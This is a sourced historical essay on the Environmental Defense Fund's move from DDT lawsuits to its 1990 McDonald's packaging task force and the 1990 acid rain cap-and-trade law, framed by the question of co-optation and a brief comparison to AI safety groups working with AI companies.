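# Corporate Partnerships and Market-Based Environmentalism as an Access Strategy: The Environmental Defense Fund and Its Parallels in AI Safety

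## From lawsuits to negotiation: the Environmental Defense Fund, 1967 to 1988

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) is an American environmental organization based in New York. Ten people founded it in 1967 to stop the spraying of the insecticide DDT, and in its early years it worked mainly by suing. From the mid-1980s it also negotiated with individual companies over how they ran their businesses and campaigned for laws that let polluters buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. It is now one of the larger groups of its kind, with more than 1,000 staff and revenue of about $313 million in 2024.

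Both of the newer methods are part of an access strategy, in which an organization seeks change by building a working relationship with the companies or officials who make the decision, whether or not it also opposes them. Supporters credit the strategy with results that lawsuits could not have won. Critics reply that EDF improved polluters' reputations and got little in return. Several AI safety organizations have since made a similar choice and work inside or alongside the companies that build the most capable systems. Their arrangements are recent, but EDF's go back forty years, long enough to see how some of them turned out.

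### Suing over DDT

In 1966, before the Environmental Defense Fund existed, Carol Yannacone sued the mosquito control commission of Suffolk County, on Long Island, to stop it using DDT. Her husband Victor, a lawyer, argued the case that November. A profile of him, Sports Illustrated's *All He Wants to Save Is the World* (1969), explains that the suit was new because the Yannacones sued on behalf of everyone in the county and asked for an injunction, a court order to stop, without seeking money. Earlier plaintiffs had complained of damage to their own property, and a 1957 suit of that sort over federal spraying had failed. Local scientists, including Charles Wurster, supplied the evidence. Wurster, a biologist, had already shown that DDT was killing birds in Hanover, New Hampshire.

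The judge temporarily barred the spraying, then ruled that the legislature, not a court, should decide about DDT, so the plaintiffs lost. But the commission never went back to DDT, and New York State banned it in 1971. "We won while losing," Wurster recalled in the Environmental Defense Fund's *DDT wars and the birth of EDF* (2015). He, Victor Yannacone and eight others incorporated EDF the year after the trial. In its prospectus of about 1970, preserved in Stony Brook University's *Environmental Defense Fund Archive*, EDF reasoned that scientific knowledge influences policy far more as court testimony than as a journal article.

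Victor Yannacone's battle cry, "Sue the bastards," became EDF's unofficial motto. Most of the defendants in the DDT cases were public bodies rather than companies: the county commission, Michigan's Department of Agriculture, the federal Department of Agriculture and later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EDF did not always need a verdict. In Montana it sued the paper company Hoerner Waldorf over air pollution, and according to *Sue the Bastards*, an article in Time from the early 1970s, bad publicity embarrassed the company into installing controls before the case ended. After Yannacone left in 1969, EDF's new lawyers stopped suing polluters indiscriminately and chose cases that would set precedents.

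The federal campaign against DDT took four years. In October 1969 EDF and its allies petitioned the Secretary of Agriculture to cancel all of DDT's registrations, the government permits required to sell it. He acted against only a few minor uses. EDF went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled in 1970 that such groups had standing, the legal right to bring the case. The following January Chief Judge David Bazelon (1971), in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus*, held that the government must open cancellation proceedings whenever there is a substantial question about a pesticide's safety, and that the manufacturer must then prove the product safe. EPA, which had by then taken over pesticide regulation, held hearings, and its examiner recommended keeping DDT on the market. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the agency, overruled the examiner in June 1972 and banned nearly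 all uses. The appeals court upheld the ban in December 1973, which Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974) called "something of a Christmas present for environmentalists."

American use of DDT had already fallen by more than four fifths before the ban began. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) put it at nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 and about 13 million in 1971. The agency attributed the decline to insect resistance, better substitutes, public concern, and government restrictions on some uses since 1969. EDF can claim some credit for the last two but very little for the others. Without the lawsuits, DDT use would probably have gone on shrinking, but it is much less clear whether cotton growers, who used most of what was left, would have given it up altogether.

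### Regulation under Reagan

New federal rules became harder to get after Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. Civil Beat's *What Ronald Reagan Started Donald Trump May Finish* (2025) recounts that he ordered agencies that year to send every proposed rule to the White House budget office before making it public. He also appointed Anne Gorsuch, a Colorado legislator who shared his distrust of government, to run EPA. The agency's hazardous waste enforcement staff fell from 311 in 1981 to 75 in 1983, Time reported, and the number of civil pollution cases it sent to the Justice Department each year dropped from 200 to 100. Several of the main environmental laws came up for renewal in 1982, and Resources for the Future's *An Era of Limits* found that environmentalists were in the unfamiliar position of resisting other people's proposals.

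This is easy to overstate. Gorsuch resigned in March 1983, and the Environmental Law Institute's *When Only Congress Can, It Can't* describes the 1980s as a decade when Congress renewed and strengthened the laws of the 1970s. Congress tightened the hazardous waste law in 1984 and the drinking water law in 1986, and it amended the Clean Water Act over Reagan's veto in 1987. The economist Thomas Lyon, writing for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, also argues that lawsuits by private groups became an essential part of enforcement because the administration was doing less of its own.

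Sulfur dioxide from coal-burning power plants was killing fish and trees in the Northeast and Canada, but legislation to address acid rain was deadlocked. In *The epic journey of a modest proposal*, the journalist John Fialka (2016) counts more than 70 bills, none of which passed. The claim that ordinary regulation had stalled is therefore strong for acid rain, but fairly weak for environmental law in general.

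### Krupp and the "third stage"

EDF had begun to change before Reagan took office. Wurster dates its interest in economic incentives to 1973, when the founders saw that scientists and lawyers could not make economic arguments and started to hire economists. EDF's leaders would for years cite an example from its California office. In the late 1970s Pacific Gas & Electric, then the country's largest investor-owned utility, planned to build $20 billion worth of large coal and nuclear plants. An EDF lawyer, an economist and a computer analyst proposed an alternative that combined cogeneration (using the waste heat from making electricity), voltage controls and insulation that the utility would pay for. Their computer model showed that this package would meet the same demand at lower cost. The company eventually dropped the plants.

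Fred Krupp took over EDF in October 1984, aged about 30. He was a lawyer who had founded a Connecticut group to take polluters to court, but he had come to think that lawsuits alone were not enough. He recalled in strategy+business' *The Making of a Market-Minded Environmentalist*, an essay from the time of the 2008 election campaign, that most of the staff disagreed. Many wanted an organization of first-class litigators. One of the biggest donors left over the new direction, and Krupp laid off seven of 47 employees. Fialka attributes the layoffs to the donor's departure, but Krupp says EDF was already spending $3 million a year on an income of $2.25 million, so the new direction may have had less to do with the layoffs than it seems. In 1985 Krupp hired Dan Dudek, an economist who wanted to build a working market in pollution reductions.

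In November 1986 Krupp set out the case in *The Wall Street Journal*. He divided American environmentalism into stages, which he later called waves. The first, in Theodore Roosevelt's time, protected land and wildlife from reckless exploitation. The second, which people usually date from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in 1962, tried to halt pollution and produced the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and EPA. The third was now emerging, and it started from the needs behind the projects that environmentalists fight. Behind dams, power plants, pesticides and waste dumps, Krupp wrote, "there are nearly always legitimate social needs" for water, electricity, food and jobs. He argued that the need for water remains after a group blocks a dam, so somebody will propose another, but that the group could solve the problem for good by finding a better way to supply the water. That takes economists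 and engineers as well as lawyers, and it can mean coalitions with former enemies.

Krupp expected to be accused of selling out and answered the charge in advance. The third stage was "in no sense a move toward compromise," he wrote, and it would still need advocates, in court if necessary. He said that it did not repudiate the laws of the second stage and that strong regulation of pollution would still be necessary. He presented market-oriented incentives as a way for regulation to achieve more at lower cost.

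None of Krupp's three examples was a voluntary agreement between an environmental group and an ordinary consumer company, the kind of deal EDF would make with McDonald's a few years later. The best was Pacific Gas & Electric, but EDF did not win that case by persuasion alone. Its attorney David Roe argued it before the state's utility regulators, who had power over the company. Utilities elsewhere were also cancelling nuclear plants in those years, as costs rose and demand grew more slowly than they had forecast. Krupp also cited the manufacturer 3M, which had saved $328 million by reducing its waste, but that was 3M's own program, and he mentioned no environmental group involved in it. The third example was a recycling plan for Chester, Pennsylvania, which a Washington institute had helped the city draw up.

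The argument also depends on the phrase "nearly always," since it works only where some alternative serves both the public need and the company's interest. Where cleaning up simply costs money, Krupp's article relies on the regulation he had promised to keep. *Thirty Years of Third-Stage Environmentalism*, published in HuffPost, later complained that politicians had learned from the promise of gains for everyone to reject any rule with a cost.

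Krupp did not start the change of mood, and he said that no group could claim to have caused it. *Influence of American NGOs on Environmental Decisions and Policies* describes a gradual shift from confrontation toward cooperation across the American movement between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. EDF made this shift earlier than most groups and took it further. On the day the article appeared, C. Boyden Gray, counsel to Vice President George H. W. Bush, called Krupp and invited him to the White House.

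### A deal with one company and a law for all of them

Krupp's article grouped two different approaches together, and people who praise or attack EDF still tend to treat them as one. The first is a voluntary agreement with a single company, which can usually leave the agreement and whose competitors aren't bound by it. The second is a law that uses a market to regulate a whole industry, whether or not the companies agree. Under cap-and-trade, the version EDF promoted for acid rain, the government limits total emissions and companies trade the permits that add up to the limit. Krupp wrote in strategy+business that the system "requires mandatory cuts in pollution and a government-created market."

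The usual opposite of market-based law is command-and-control regulation, which sets a uniform emission rate or prescribes the equipment each polluter must use. Krupp objected that these rules could force a plant to buy a scrubber, a device that strips sulfur dioxide out of smoke, even when its engineers knew a cheaper way to make the same cut. EDF and its more traditional colleagues agreed that the government should compel companies to cut pollution, but disagreed about how.

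If the acid rain law worked, that is evidence for market-based law and for EDF's access to the White House, but it is almost no evidence about whether a packaging agreement with a restaurant chain does any good. Lyon argues that the value of voluntary deals depends on "what the alternative is." Regulation covers every firm at once, while a partnership covers only a few, so where effective regulation is achievable, partnerships may weaken the political will to pass it. Where special interests have blocked regulation, a partnership may be the only option. Lyon also notes that the more environmental groups sued over binding rules, the more industry and government came to prefer voluntary agreements, because those gave the groups less to sue over.

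### Co-optation, and three questions for every case

In the 1986 article, Krupp mentioned critics who thought the political system had already co-opted environmentalists. The term comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick, whose *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examined the Tennessee Valley Authority. The Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity across a poor region of the South, needed local support to survive. It won some by handing its farm program to the state agricultural colleges and, through them, to the established farm lobby. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organization takes outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to itself.

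He distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, the institution gives outsiders a visible role and a share of the responsibility but keeps control of the decisions. In informal co-optation, it gives them real power because they are too strong to refuse. The farm program was informal co-optation, and the farm interests used their power to turn the agency against some of its own conservation policies.

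Critics of groups like EDF nearly always mean something closer to formal co-optation. From here on, "co-optation" has that narrower sense and means that a critic given a role inside an institution comes to serve its interests or lend it legitimacy without changing what it does. Having a role inside an institution is therefore not proof of co-optation, and one has to look at what the institution did afterwards.

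That suggests three questions to ask about each case, beginning with McDonald's. The first is what changed, meaning something a company or government did, such as tons of sulfur it stopped emitting, and not something it announced. The second is what would have happened anyway. DDT shows why this question is needed, since most of the decline came before the ban. The third is what the group gave up. Besides money, this may include its freedom to criticize or sue, the trust of its allies, a stronger demand that it dropped, or the use of its good name.

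In its early lawsuits, EDF owed nothing to the people it sued, and when it lost it could sue again. By the end of 1988 it had lost a major donor and some friends over its new strategy. Barry Commoner, one of the best-known environmentalists in the country, called the approach "cynical and gutless." EDF still went to court in the 1980s to protect wetlands, and it testified against an EPA proposal to abolish the limits on lead in gasoline.

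## The McDonald's packaging agreement, 1989 to 1991

EDF's first agreement with a consumer company, McDonald's, is best known for getting rid of a plastic hamburger box. McDonald's had adopted the box partly for environmental reasons. In the 1970s, when people worried that packaging was using up too many trees, founder Ray Kroc asked the Stanford Research Institute to compare the company's paperboard boxes with polystyrene foam. According to a University of Michigan teaching case from WDI Publishing, the institute preferred foam because it took less energy to make and, unlike coated paperboard, was recyclable. By the late 1980s McDonald's sold its larger sandwiches in hinged foam boxes, called clamshells, and was one of the largest users of polystyrene in the United States.

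### The McToxics campaign

The Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste, not EDF, started the campaign against the clamshell. The group helped local people fight dumps and incinerators. Lois Gibbs had founded it after leading her neighbors at Love Canal, a part of Niagara Falls, New York, with a chemical dump beneath it. The Clearinghouse wanted companies to produce less waste, and it looked for a conspicuous target vulnerable to public pressure. McDonald's fit because it advertised itself as a good corporate citizen and many of its customers were children.

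Brian Lipsett (1993), the Clearinghouse's research analyst, recounted the campaign in a witness statement for the McLibel trial, a libel case that McDonald's brought in London against two activists. His account is detailed but partisan, since he appeared for the activists. Vermonters Organized for Cleanup picketed restaurants in Vermont on August 1, 1987, and more than 200 protests followed around the country that October. Campaigners turned the company's clown into "Ronald McToxic," and schoolchildren joined the pickets.

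EDF first became involved five days after the Vermont pickets, when McDonald's announced that its suppliers would stop making foam with CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer. EDF and two other national groups welcomed the change. But one of the replacement gases, HCFC-22, had until recently been called CFC-22, and it still damaged ozone, though less. The national groups later protested that they had told the packaging companies not to describe it as "not a CFC." The Clearinghouse objected to the whole bargain because it opposed the box itself, whatever gas was used to make it.

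McDonald's then looked for ways to keep the box. In 1988 Shelby Yastrow, its general counsel and the executive in charge of environmental affairs, said he would like to buy an incinerator for every restaurant. When Greenpeace told people living near a trial incinerator in the Chicago area what it was, they forced it to close. McDonald's next turned to recycling. Lipsett (1994), in *McLibel Trial Testimony on Polystyrene*, said that at a 1989 meeting in Washington, Yastrow promised the Clearinghouse that McDonald's would start to recycle foam and would fly local activists to its headquarters for talks. In return, the Clearinghouse called off a picket at the opening of the company's 10,000th restaurant. The recycling began, but Lipsett said McDonald's refused to hold the talks once the restaurant had opened.

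So the confrontational group had tried a bargain of its own, and it gave up its leverage before the company had kept its side. The group then went back to confrontation. It sent members labels with Yastrow's address and asked them to mail him their used clamshells, which piled up in the company's mail room.

Local governments were a more direct threat. Berkeley; Portland, Oregon; Freeport, Maine; and Suffolk County, New York, where the DDT case had begun, all passed bans on foam food packaging. Packaging manufacturers sued Suffolk County to stop its ban. McDonald's was clearly tracking the bans, since at the 1989 meeting Yastrow himself handed the Clearinghouse a list, about five pages long, of places that had them or were considering them.

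### EDF's offer and the terms

EDF contacted McDonald's in 1989, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Mac Attack on Solid Waste* (1991). The two had already met at packaging talks organized by the governors of the northeastern states. Marcia Aronoff, a deputy director of EDF, said in Resources for the Future's *Environmental advocacy prospects for the twenty first century* that EDF turned to McDonald's, a very large buyer of paper, because Washington was deadlocked and EDF saw little hope of persuading federal regulators to tighten their rules for making paper. Jackie Prince, an EDF scientist, also saw McDonald's 8,500 American restaurants as a place to test ideas that other companies might copy.

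The talks took about a year. On August 1, 1990, Krupp and Yastrow announced a joint task force that would spend six months studying the solid waste from McDonald's restaurants, distribution centers and suppliers. According to the trial transcript on the campaign website McSpotlight (1994), the task force had four members for McDonald's and three for EDF, who spent nearly all their time on it. EDF's staff worked shifts in the restaurants, and Prince recalled that a colleague with a doctorate in molecular biology was "a wreck" by the end of his first day.

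EDF and McDonald's signed an agreement. *McDonalds and the Environmental Defense Fund* (Sharon Livesey, 1999), a study of how the partners presented the alliance to the public, describes its main terms. EDF took no money from McDonald's. The company could not use the task force in its marketing without EDF's approval, but EDF was free to publicize it. Each side could continue its own advocacy, disagree in public and withdraw. McDonald's promised to follow the recommendations "where feasible," which left every decision with the company. "We didn't turn the management of this company over to a task force," Yastrow told the Los Angeles Times (*McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages*).

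These terms protected EDF's independence fairly well. At the press conference, Krupp said that EDF would keep suing over solid waste and was "always ready to roll out the heavy artillery." The terms did much less to bind McDonald's. If the company ignored the advice, EDF's only remedy was to say so publicly.

The agreement also limited what the two sides would discuss. Livesey argues that it excluded the convenience of fast food, and the throwaway habits that go with it, from the start. Yastrow later said he had known that EDF would not press for anything economically unreasonable, such as serving hamburgers on Wedgwood china.

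### The clamshell decision

McDonald's began recycling foam in 450 New England restaurants in 1989 and later expanded the program to about 1,000, including some in California and Oregon. In late October 1990, the company decided, without consulting the task force, to extend it to every restaurant in the country. Krupp called Ed Rensi, the president of McDonald's USA, and told him that he would publicly refuse to endorse the program, according to the Michigan case. Livesey describes a stronger threat, to oppose it publicly.

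Several days of phone calls and meetings followed, which Yastrow described as "very intense." EDF had long supported recycling but argued that using less material was better. A thin paper wrap would suit the kitchens as well as the foam box did and would take up 90% less space. Even an expanded recycling program would miss the 60% of packages that customers took out of the restaurant. Yastrow said EDF also told the company how environmentalists would react, "because they have a finger on the pulse there."

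The recycling was going badly anyway. A McDonald's witness conceded in a June 1993 statement, hosted on McSpotlight, that few customers took part and that those who did sorted their trash poorly. Lipsett describes a recycler that stockpiled the company's used foam for months while waiting for a purchase order. It then dumped some of the 16.5 tons in landfills and returned the rest, with a bill of nearly $50,000 for dealing with the smell and vermin.

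On November 1, 1990, McDonald's announced that it would drop foam for its main sandwiches and a few other items, which together used three quarters of its foam containers. Jeff Dieffenbach's *Paperboard versus Polystyrene (PS) Foam Clamshell Containers* put the amount at 18,200 of the 34,100 metric tons of polystyrene that the company used each year. Krupp called the decision an "environmental touchdown." Rensi said that some studies found foam environmentally sound but that "our customers just don't feel good about it." McDonald's also declined to hold a joint press conference with EDF. Livesey suggests that the company wanted to save face with its foam suppliers.

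McDonald's was catching up with its competitors. GlobaLens' *McDonald's (B2)* (1995), another of the Michigan cases, notes that Burger King and Wendy's did not package their sandwiches in foam. It also reports that EDF described the new wrap to its members as an "interim step."

### The 42 initiatives

On April 16, 1991, the task force published a plan with 42 initiatives, few of which customers would notice. According to EDF's web page *McDonald's saves billions cutting waste*, nearly 80% of the company's waste arose behind the counter, in food preparation and supply. McDonald's therefore planned measures such as replacing the boxes that meat arrived in with washable containers and recycling its restaurants' cardboard. Smaller napkins would use 21% less paper, and carry-out bags would be made of unbleached brown paper. Stanford Social Innovation Review considered the widest-reaching measure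 to be a requirement that suppliers ship goods in boxes with 35% recycled content, which would create a market for the restaurants' own waste cardboard.

Many of the other items were only tests. McDonald's agreed to try refillable coffee mugs, reusable salad lids, bulk condiment dispensers, and composting food and paper. By June 1993, according to the company's witness statement, the list had grown from 42 initiatives to 80, and McDonald's had introduced more than 40 of them.

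The Associated Press reported in *McDonald's Out to Cut Garbage* (Roanoke Times, 1991) that the aim was to eliminate at least 80% of the restaurants' garbage. Ten years after the alliance began, McDonald's and the Environmental Defense Fund jointly announced that McDonald's had eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging, recycled more than 1 million tons of cardboard, and reduced restaurant waste by 30%.

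The Associated Press story allows a rough check of the partners' 30% claim. Before the changes began, the American restaurants sent about 2 million pounds (1,000 tons) of garbage a day to landfills and incinerators, or about 3.65 million tons in ten years. The packaging eliminated is roughly 4% of that total and the cardboard recycled roughly 27%, which together are close to the claimed 30%. These percentages are, if anything, too high, because the calculation ignores growth in the number of American restaurants, which rose from 8,500 to 12,500 over the decade.

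If the partners' figures are right, the reduction was real but less than half of what they had aimed for, and most of it came from recycling cardboard. The 4% understates the effect of the clamshell decision, because foam is light and bulky and the wrap's great advantage was that it took up less space. All the ten-year figures come from EDF and McDonald's, which both wanted the partnership to look good. A joint statement from McDonald's and the Environmental Defense Fund (2010) repeated them, giving the 150,000 tons as 300 million pounds.

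The financial savings are less clear. Kate Kellogg, writing for the University of Michigan after two task force members spoke there, reported that McDonald's had saved about $1 million by the end of the collaboration. The 2010 statement says only that the changes came at no additional cost. EDF's web page estimates savings of $6 million a year under a headline that says "billions," though saving $1 billion at that rate would take more than 160 years.

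Some of this would have happened without EDF. McDonald's had been trimming its packaging since the 1970s because packaging costs money. A lighter sandwich wrap in 1978 saved 3 million pounds of packaging a year, and a lighter foam hot cup in 1983 saved 9 million. Donella Meadows, the environmental writer, credited the company with saving another 4 million pounds a year by shipping orange juice as frozen concentrate. Together, these changes saved 16 million pounds a year, compared with an average of 30 million a year in the partnership's ten-year figure. The anniversary announcement also listed $3 billion spent on products made from recycled materials, but McDonald's had launched its program to buy such products in April 1990, four months before the task force existed.

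The case that EDF influenced McDonald's is stronger for the behind-the-counter work. Keith Magnuson, McDonald's director of operations development, said he was "somewhere between surprised and ..." at how much of the garbage the restaurants could avoid, reuse, recycle or compost. Livesey found that McDonald's had chosen packaging on cost and quality before the task force and added environmental criteria afterwards. Landfills were closing around the country, so McDonald's would probably have recycled more cardboard without EDF, but it might have started later and done less.

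### Paper or foam

Rayport and Lodge (1990), who both taught at Harvard Business School, wrote in *Fed a Line, Ronald Goes Green* that McDonald's had done "the wrong thing for the wrong reasons." They pointed out that fast-food packaging made up about a third of 1% of the country's solid waste, and they blamed the government for leaving a technical question to consumers who did not understand it.

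Their main evidence was a life-cycle assessment, a study that adds up the energy and pollution involved in a product from raw material to disposal. Franklin Associates, a research firm in Kansas, had found that a foam box took 30% less energy and caused 46% less air pollution than a paperboard one. But McDonald's was switching to a thin wrap, not a paperboard box. The Christian Science Monitor's *Impact Studies Rouse Debate* reports that the wrap weighed a third as much as the box. When Richard Denison, EDF's senior scientist on the task force, redid the calculations for the wrap, he found that it took less energy than foam and caused less air pollution, water pollution and solid waste.

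Denison was defending his own decision, so his result deserves some caution. Franklin's own numbers, which came up at the McLibel trial, support part of it. In the transcript on McSpotlight, 10,000 paper wraps take up 2 cubic feet as waste, 88% less than the 16.5 cubic feet for 10,000 foam boxes. The company's written statement had said that Franklin judged paper wraps superior, but its witness corrected this under questioning, saying that the researchers had supplied figures and drawn no conclusion about which material was better.

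The chemist Martin Hocking compared hot-drink cups in *Paper Versus Polystyrene* and strongly favored foam. A paper cup needs about six times as much material by weight as a foam one. Making it uses about as much oil and gas as making a foam one, plus the wood, and some 36 times as much electricity. This is consistent with Denison because whether paper beats foam depends on the use. Paper does well when a thin sheet is enough and badly when a stiff container is needed. Neither Franklin nor Hocking accounted for how toxic the different pollutants were, which could change the result in either direction. For sandwiches, the wrap was probably better for the environment, but the gain was small.

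McDonald's kept its foam coffee cups for more than twenty years. As You Sow, a group that presses companies through shareholder votes, filed a proposal against them in 2011. McDonald's tried paper cups in about 2,000 restaurants in 2012, and *McDonald's Agrees to Phase Out Polystyrene Cups* (Elks, 2013) reported that the company would adopt them at all 14,000 American outlets. Nation's Restaurant News' *McDonald's to phase out plastic foam cups* describes the change as a rollout over several years. Some restaurants still used foam for cold drinks and food trays, and so did some markets abroad. After another shareholder proposal won 32% of the vote in 2017, McDonald's said it would stop using foam packaging worldwide by the end of 2018.

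### Who deserves the credit

The New York Times credited EDF with the clamshell decision, which angered the people who had been picketing for three years. Peter Montague (1990), in *McDonalds Caves In to Pressure From Kids*, called the newspaper "entirely misinformed" and wrote that McDonald's had brought EDF in only "at the bitter end when the jig was up." Gibbs's organization, now called CHEJ, still resented this decades later. CHEJ (2018) recalled that children had led the campaign and that EDF's reward was a photograph in People magazine. Krupp had said only that the task force "helped to persuade" the company. Yet EDF has received more of the credit over time, and EBSCO's reference article *McToxics Campaign Begins* even names EDF as the group that started the protests.

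Montague was wrong that the jig was up. Three years of protest had forced McDonald's to do something about foam, but the company had settled on recycling it and was about to extend the recycling to the whole country. It changed course within days of EDF's objection, and Yastrow said that EDF "kept our feet in the fire."

EDF had little to threaten McDonald's with except bad publicity, which the company feared because of the campaign. Langert, the McDonald's environmental manager who sat on the task force, said the company had wanted an outside partner because of the wall between it and environmentalists. Lipsett says the Clearinghouse urged its supporters to call EDF's toll-free number and complain about the alliance. He believes that these calls, and dissent among EDF's own staff and board, stiffened EDF's position. He could not have known what moved Krupp, but his explanation is plausible.

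Lipsett's best argument is that McDonald's kept using foam in places such as Bavaria, where it had faced no campaign like McToxics. He concluded that without the campaign it would have kept foam in the United States too. But EDF's task force also covered only the United States, so the comparison cannot separate the campaign's effect from EDF's. Most likely, the campaign and the local bans would eventually have ended McDonald's use of the clamshell, and EDF brought the date forward and steered the company to a thin wrap instead of a nationwide recycling program that was already failing. EDF has a stronger claim to credit for the rest of the 42 initiatives, since activists were not protesting over things like meat boxes.

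### What EDF gave up

EDF kept its freedom to criticize and showed in October 1990 that it would use that freedom. McDonald's also changed its practices, so the agreement was not co-optation by the definition used here. It still had drawbacks. EDF worked to make disposable packaging less wasteful but did not address whether a restaurant should depend on it. Livesey notes that EDF compromised on reusable dishes even for customers who ate in the restaurant. Barry Commoner said that industry had compromised EDF, and Lipsett complained that EDF had consulted none of the groups that had been fighting fast-food waste.

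McDonald's also benefited from EDF's reputation, despite the clause about marketing. The company did not need to advertise the partnership because newspapers and magazines gave it free publicity. In a January 1991 poll, people rated McDonald's as more environmentally responsible than its competitors, though they rated none of them highly.

Another complaint was about how the decision was made. A week after the announcement, the Los Angeles Times column *Ecologists Wooed McDonald's Quietly* observed that neither EDF's 200,000 members nor the public had been privy to the negotiations, "although public concerns were the issue." It argued that people had previously fought over such things in courts and government hearings, where anyone could follow the arguments. Now, it said, few consumers knew whether paper was better than plastic, or why EDF had so much power.

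McDonald's was more open than most companies, which usually choose their packaging without consulting outsiders. EDF announced the task force at a press conference and published the final report. But the city councils debating foam bans offered a public alternative, and the partnership's most important decision came out of a few days of private calls between Krupp and the company. According to Livesey, Krupp said in 1995 that EDF had learned from its early experience that partners should not talk to the press.

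## How the acid rain trading law was won and how it works, 1988 to 1990

Congress created the acid rain program in Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. It was the world's first large cap-and-trade system, and EDF helped write it. EDF was advising a government that could compel power plants across the country to comply, whereas its work with McDonald's depended on the company's consent.

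### Why more than 70 bills failed

Older clean air rules had helped cause acid rain. The 1970 Clean Air Act limited pollution near its source, and utilities could comply by building tall smokestacks that sent the sulfur dioxide tens or hundreds of miles downwind, where it came down as acid. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, count more than 400 of these stacks, many over 500 feet high. The act's national emission limit also applied only to new plants, so utilities had a reason to keep their old, dirty ones running.

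A utility that wanted to emit less sulfur dioxide had two main options. It could install scrubbers and keep burning high-sulfur coal from Appalachia and the Midwest, or it could switch to low-sulfur coal, much of it from Wyoming and Montana. Any law that favored one method would therefore favor one region's miners. In 1977 environmentalists and legislators from high-sulfur coal states had worked together to pass a rule that in effect required scrubbers on every new coal plant. Joskow and Schmalensee point out in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* that the rule applied even to plants that burned low-sulfur coal.

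In the 1980s most environmental groups wanted the government to require scrubbers on the old plants too. By 1988 this was likely to cost $400 million per plant, or $20 billion for the 50 biggest polluters, according to the National Academies. The utilities replied that requiring scrubbers would send them back to the Dark Ages, as Smithsonian magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade* puts it.

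*Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air*, a University of Pittsburgh case study by McCauley, Barron and Coleman, gives the fullest account of the politics and draws on interviews with the participants. Reagan refused any amendment that limited acid rain. Midwestern states would have paid most of the cost while the Northeast got most of the benefit, and western states that already burned cleaner coal did not want to help pay. Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, represented West Virginia, which mined high-sulfur coal. Environmentalists had settled on demanding a cut of ten million tons a year and a cap on total emissions, a combination some of them called the "Holy Grail."

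Two of these obstacles disappeared in 1988. Vice President Bush, who was behind in the polls that summer, promised on the shore of Lake Erie to cut "millions of tons" of sulfur dioxide. After he won, Senate Democrats replaced Byrd with George Mitchell of Maine, a state that acid rain had hit hard. By 1989, some acid rain law was therefore fairly likely whatever EDF did. It was much less clear how strict the law would be, or whether it would involve a market.

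### From John Dales to Project 88

The idea of a market in pollution came from academic economists. In 1968 John Dales, a Canadian, published a short book, *Pollution, Property & Prices*, using Lake Ontario as its example. He proposed that a regional board limit the total waste entering the water and divide that total into rights for the main polluters. A company able to clean up cheaply could then sell its spare rights to one that was not. Dales also suggested that environmental groups could buy rights and leave them unused. He never promoted the plan, and his son told Fialka that the book went nowhere. Thomas Crocker, an American, had made a similar argument about air pollution in 1966, and in 1972 David Montgomery proved mathematically that such a market could reach a given target at the lowest cost.

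Dan Dudek, the economist whom Krupp hired in 1985, had assigned Dales to his students at the University of Massachusetts. Earlier, at the Department of Agriculture, he had learned how much farmers disliked being told what to do. By the time he joined EDF, EPA had tried trading on a small scale. It let a company exceed the limit at one smokestack if it made up for the excess at another, and it let refineries trade lead allowances while they were removing lead from gasoline. But nobody had tried a permanent national market with a fixed limit on total emissions.

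Project 88 brought the idea into national politics. In May 1988, Teresa Heinz and Wren Wirth, who both sat on EDF's board, were frustrated that the presidential candidates had so little to say about the environment. So were Wirth's husband Tim, a Democratic senator from Colorado, and David Roe, the EDF attorney from the Pacific Gas & Electric case. Together with Heinz's husband John, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, they decided to commission a report that the candidates would have to discuss. The two senators raised $100,000 in a day and hired Robert Stavins, an economist who had worked for EDF before going to Harvard for his doctorate.

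The senators released a draft that October. It recommended market incentives for problems from garbage to wetlands, including tradable permits for acid rain, but did not say how much to cut sulfur dioxide. McCauley and colleagues judge that it failed to shape the campaign, its original aim, but it proved more useful after the election. Roger Porter, who led the White House group that wrote Bush's clean air bill, said that when Democrats were suspicious of trading, he could tell them it was a Project 88 idea, which gave them "some cover." Heinz's support was especially valuable because his state mined high-sulfur coal. The project officially belonged to the two senators, but EDF's board members, lawyer and former economist had been involved from the start.

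After the election Krupp phoned C. Boyden Gray, who was about to become White House counsel. Bush had promised to be "the environmental president," and Krupp told Gray that the best way to keep the promise was to fix acid rain through emissions trading. The two had stayed in touch since Gray's call about the 1986 article. Gray needed little persuading. He had worked on the lead program, and as the vice president's counsel he had got the White House budget office to study trading in sulfur dioxide. He had also described the idea to a friend, John Henry, who thought it was crazy.

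Before Reagan left office, Gray asked EDF's staff to start drafting legislation. Dudek and Joseph Goffman, an EDF lawyer, worked closely with the White House on the first version. EDF had a detailed plan ready for an official who wanted one, so it did not have to persuade the administration.

### The missing cap

Porter's group worked from February to May 1989. Some EPA staff disliked trading, partly because the agency's small experiments with it had gone poorly. Gray's deputy recalled that these staff already had a map of the big Midwestern plants and knew which equipment they wanted on each. But ICF, a consulting firm working for EPA, estimated that cutting emissions by nine million tons would cost utilities $6 billion to $7 billion a year under conventional rules, and $3.3 billion with even limited trading.

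The White House's wording for the bill left out the cap and limited only the rate of emissions, and only at the dirtiest plants. A rate limit restricts the amount of sulfur dioxide per unit of fuel, so a plant that meets it can still double its emissions by burning twice as much coal. Nancy Kete, who managed the acid rain program at EPA, called it "a real stomach-falling-to-the-floor moment" and realized that the two sides had been "talking past each other for months."

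EDF told the White House that it would not support the bill without a cap, for economic as well as environmental reasons. Permits have a price only if they are scarce, and they stay scarce only if the government fixes the total. Without a cap, a utility would have little reason to pay for a permit or to make extra cuts in the hope of selling one. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, was furious and said that a cap would "shut the economy down," according to Gray. Bush soon accepted the cap.

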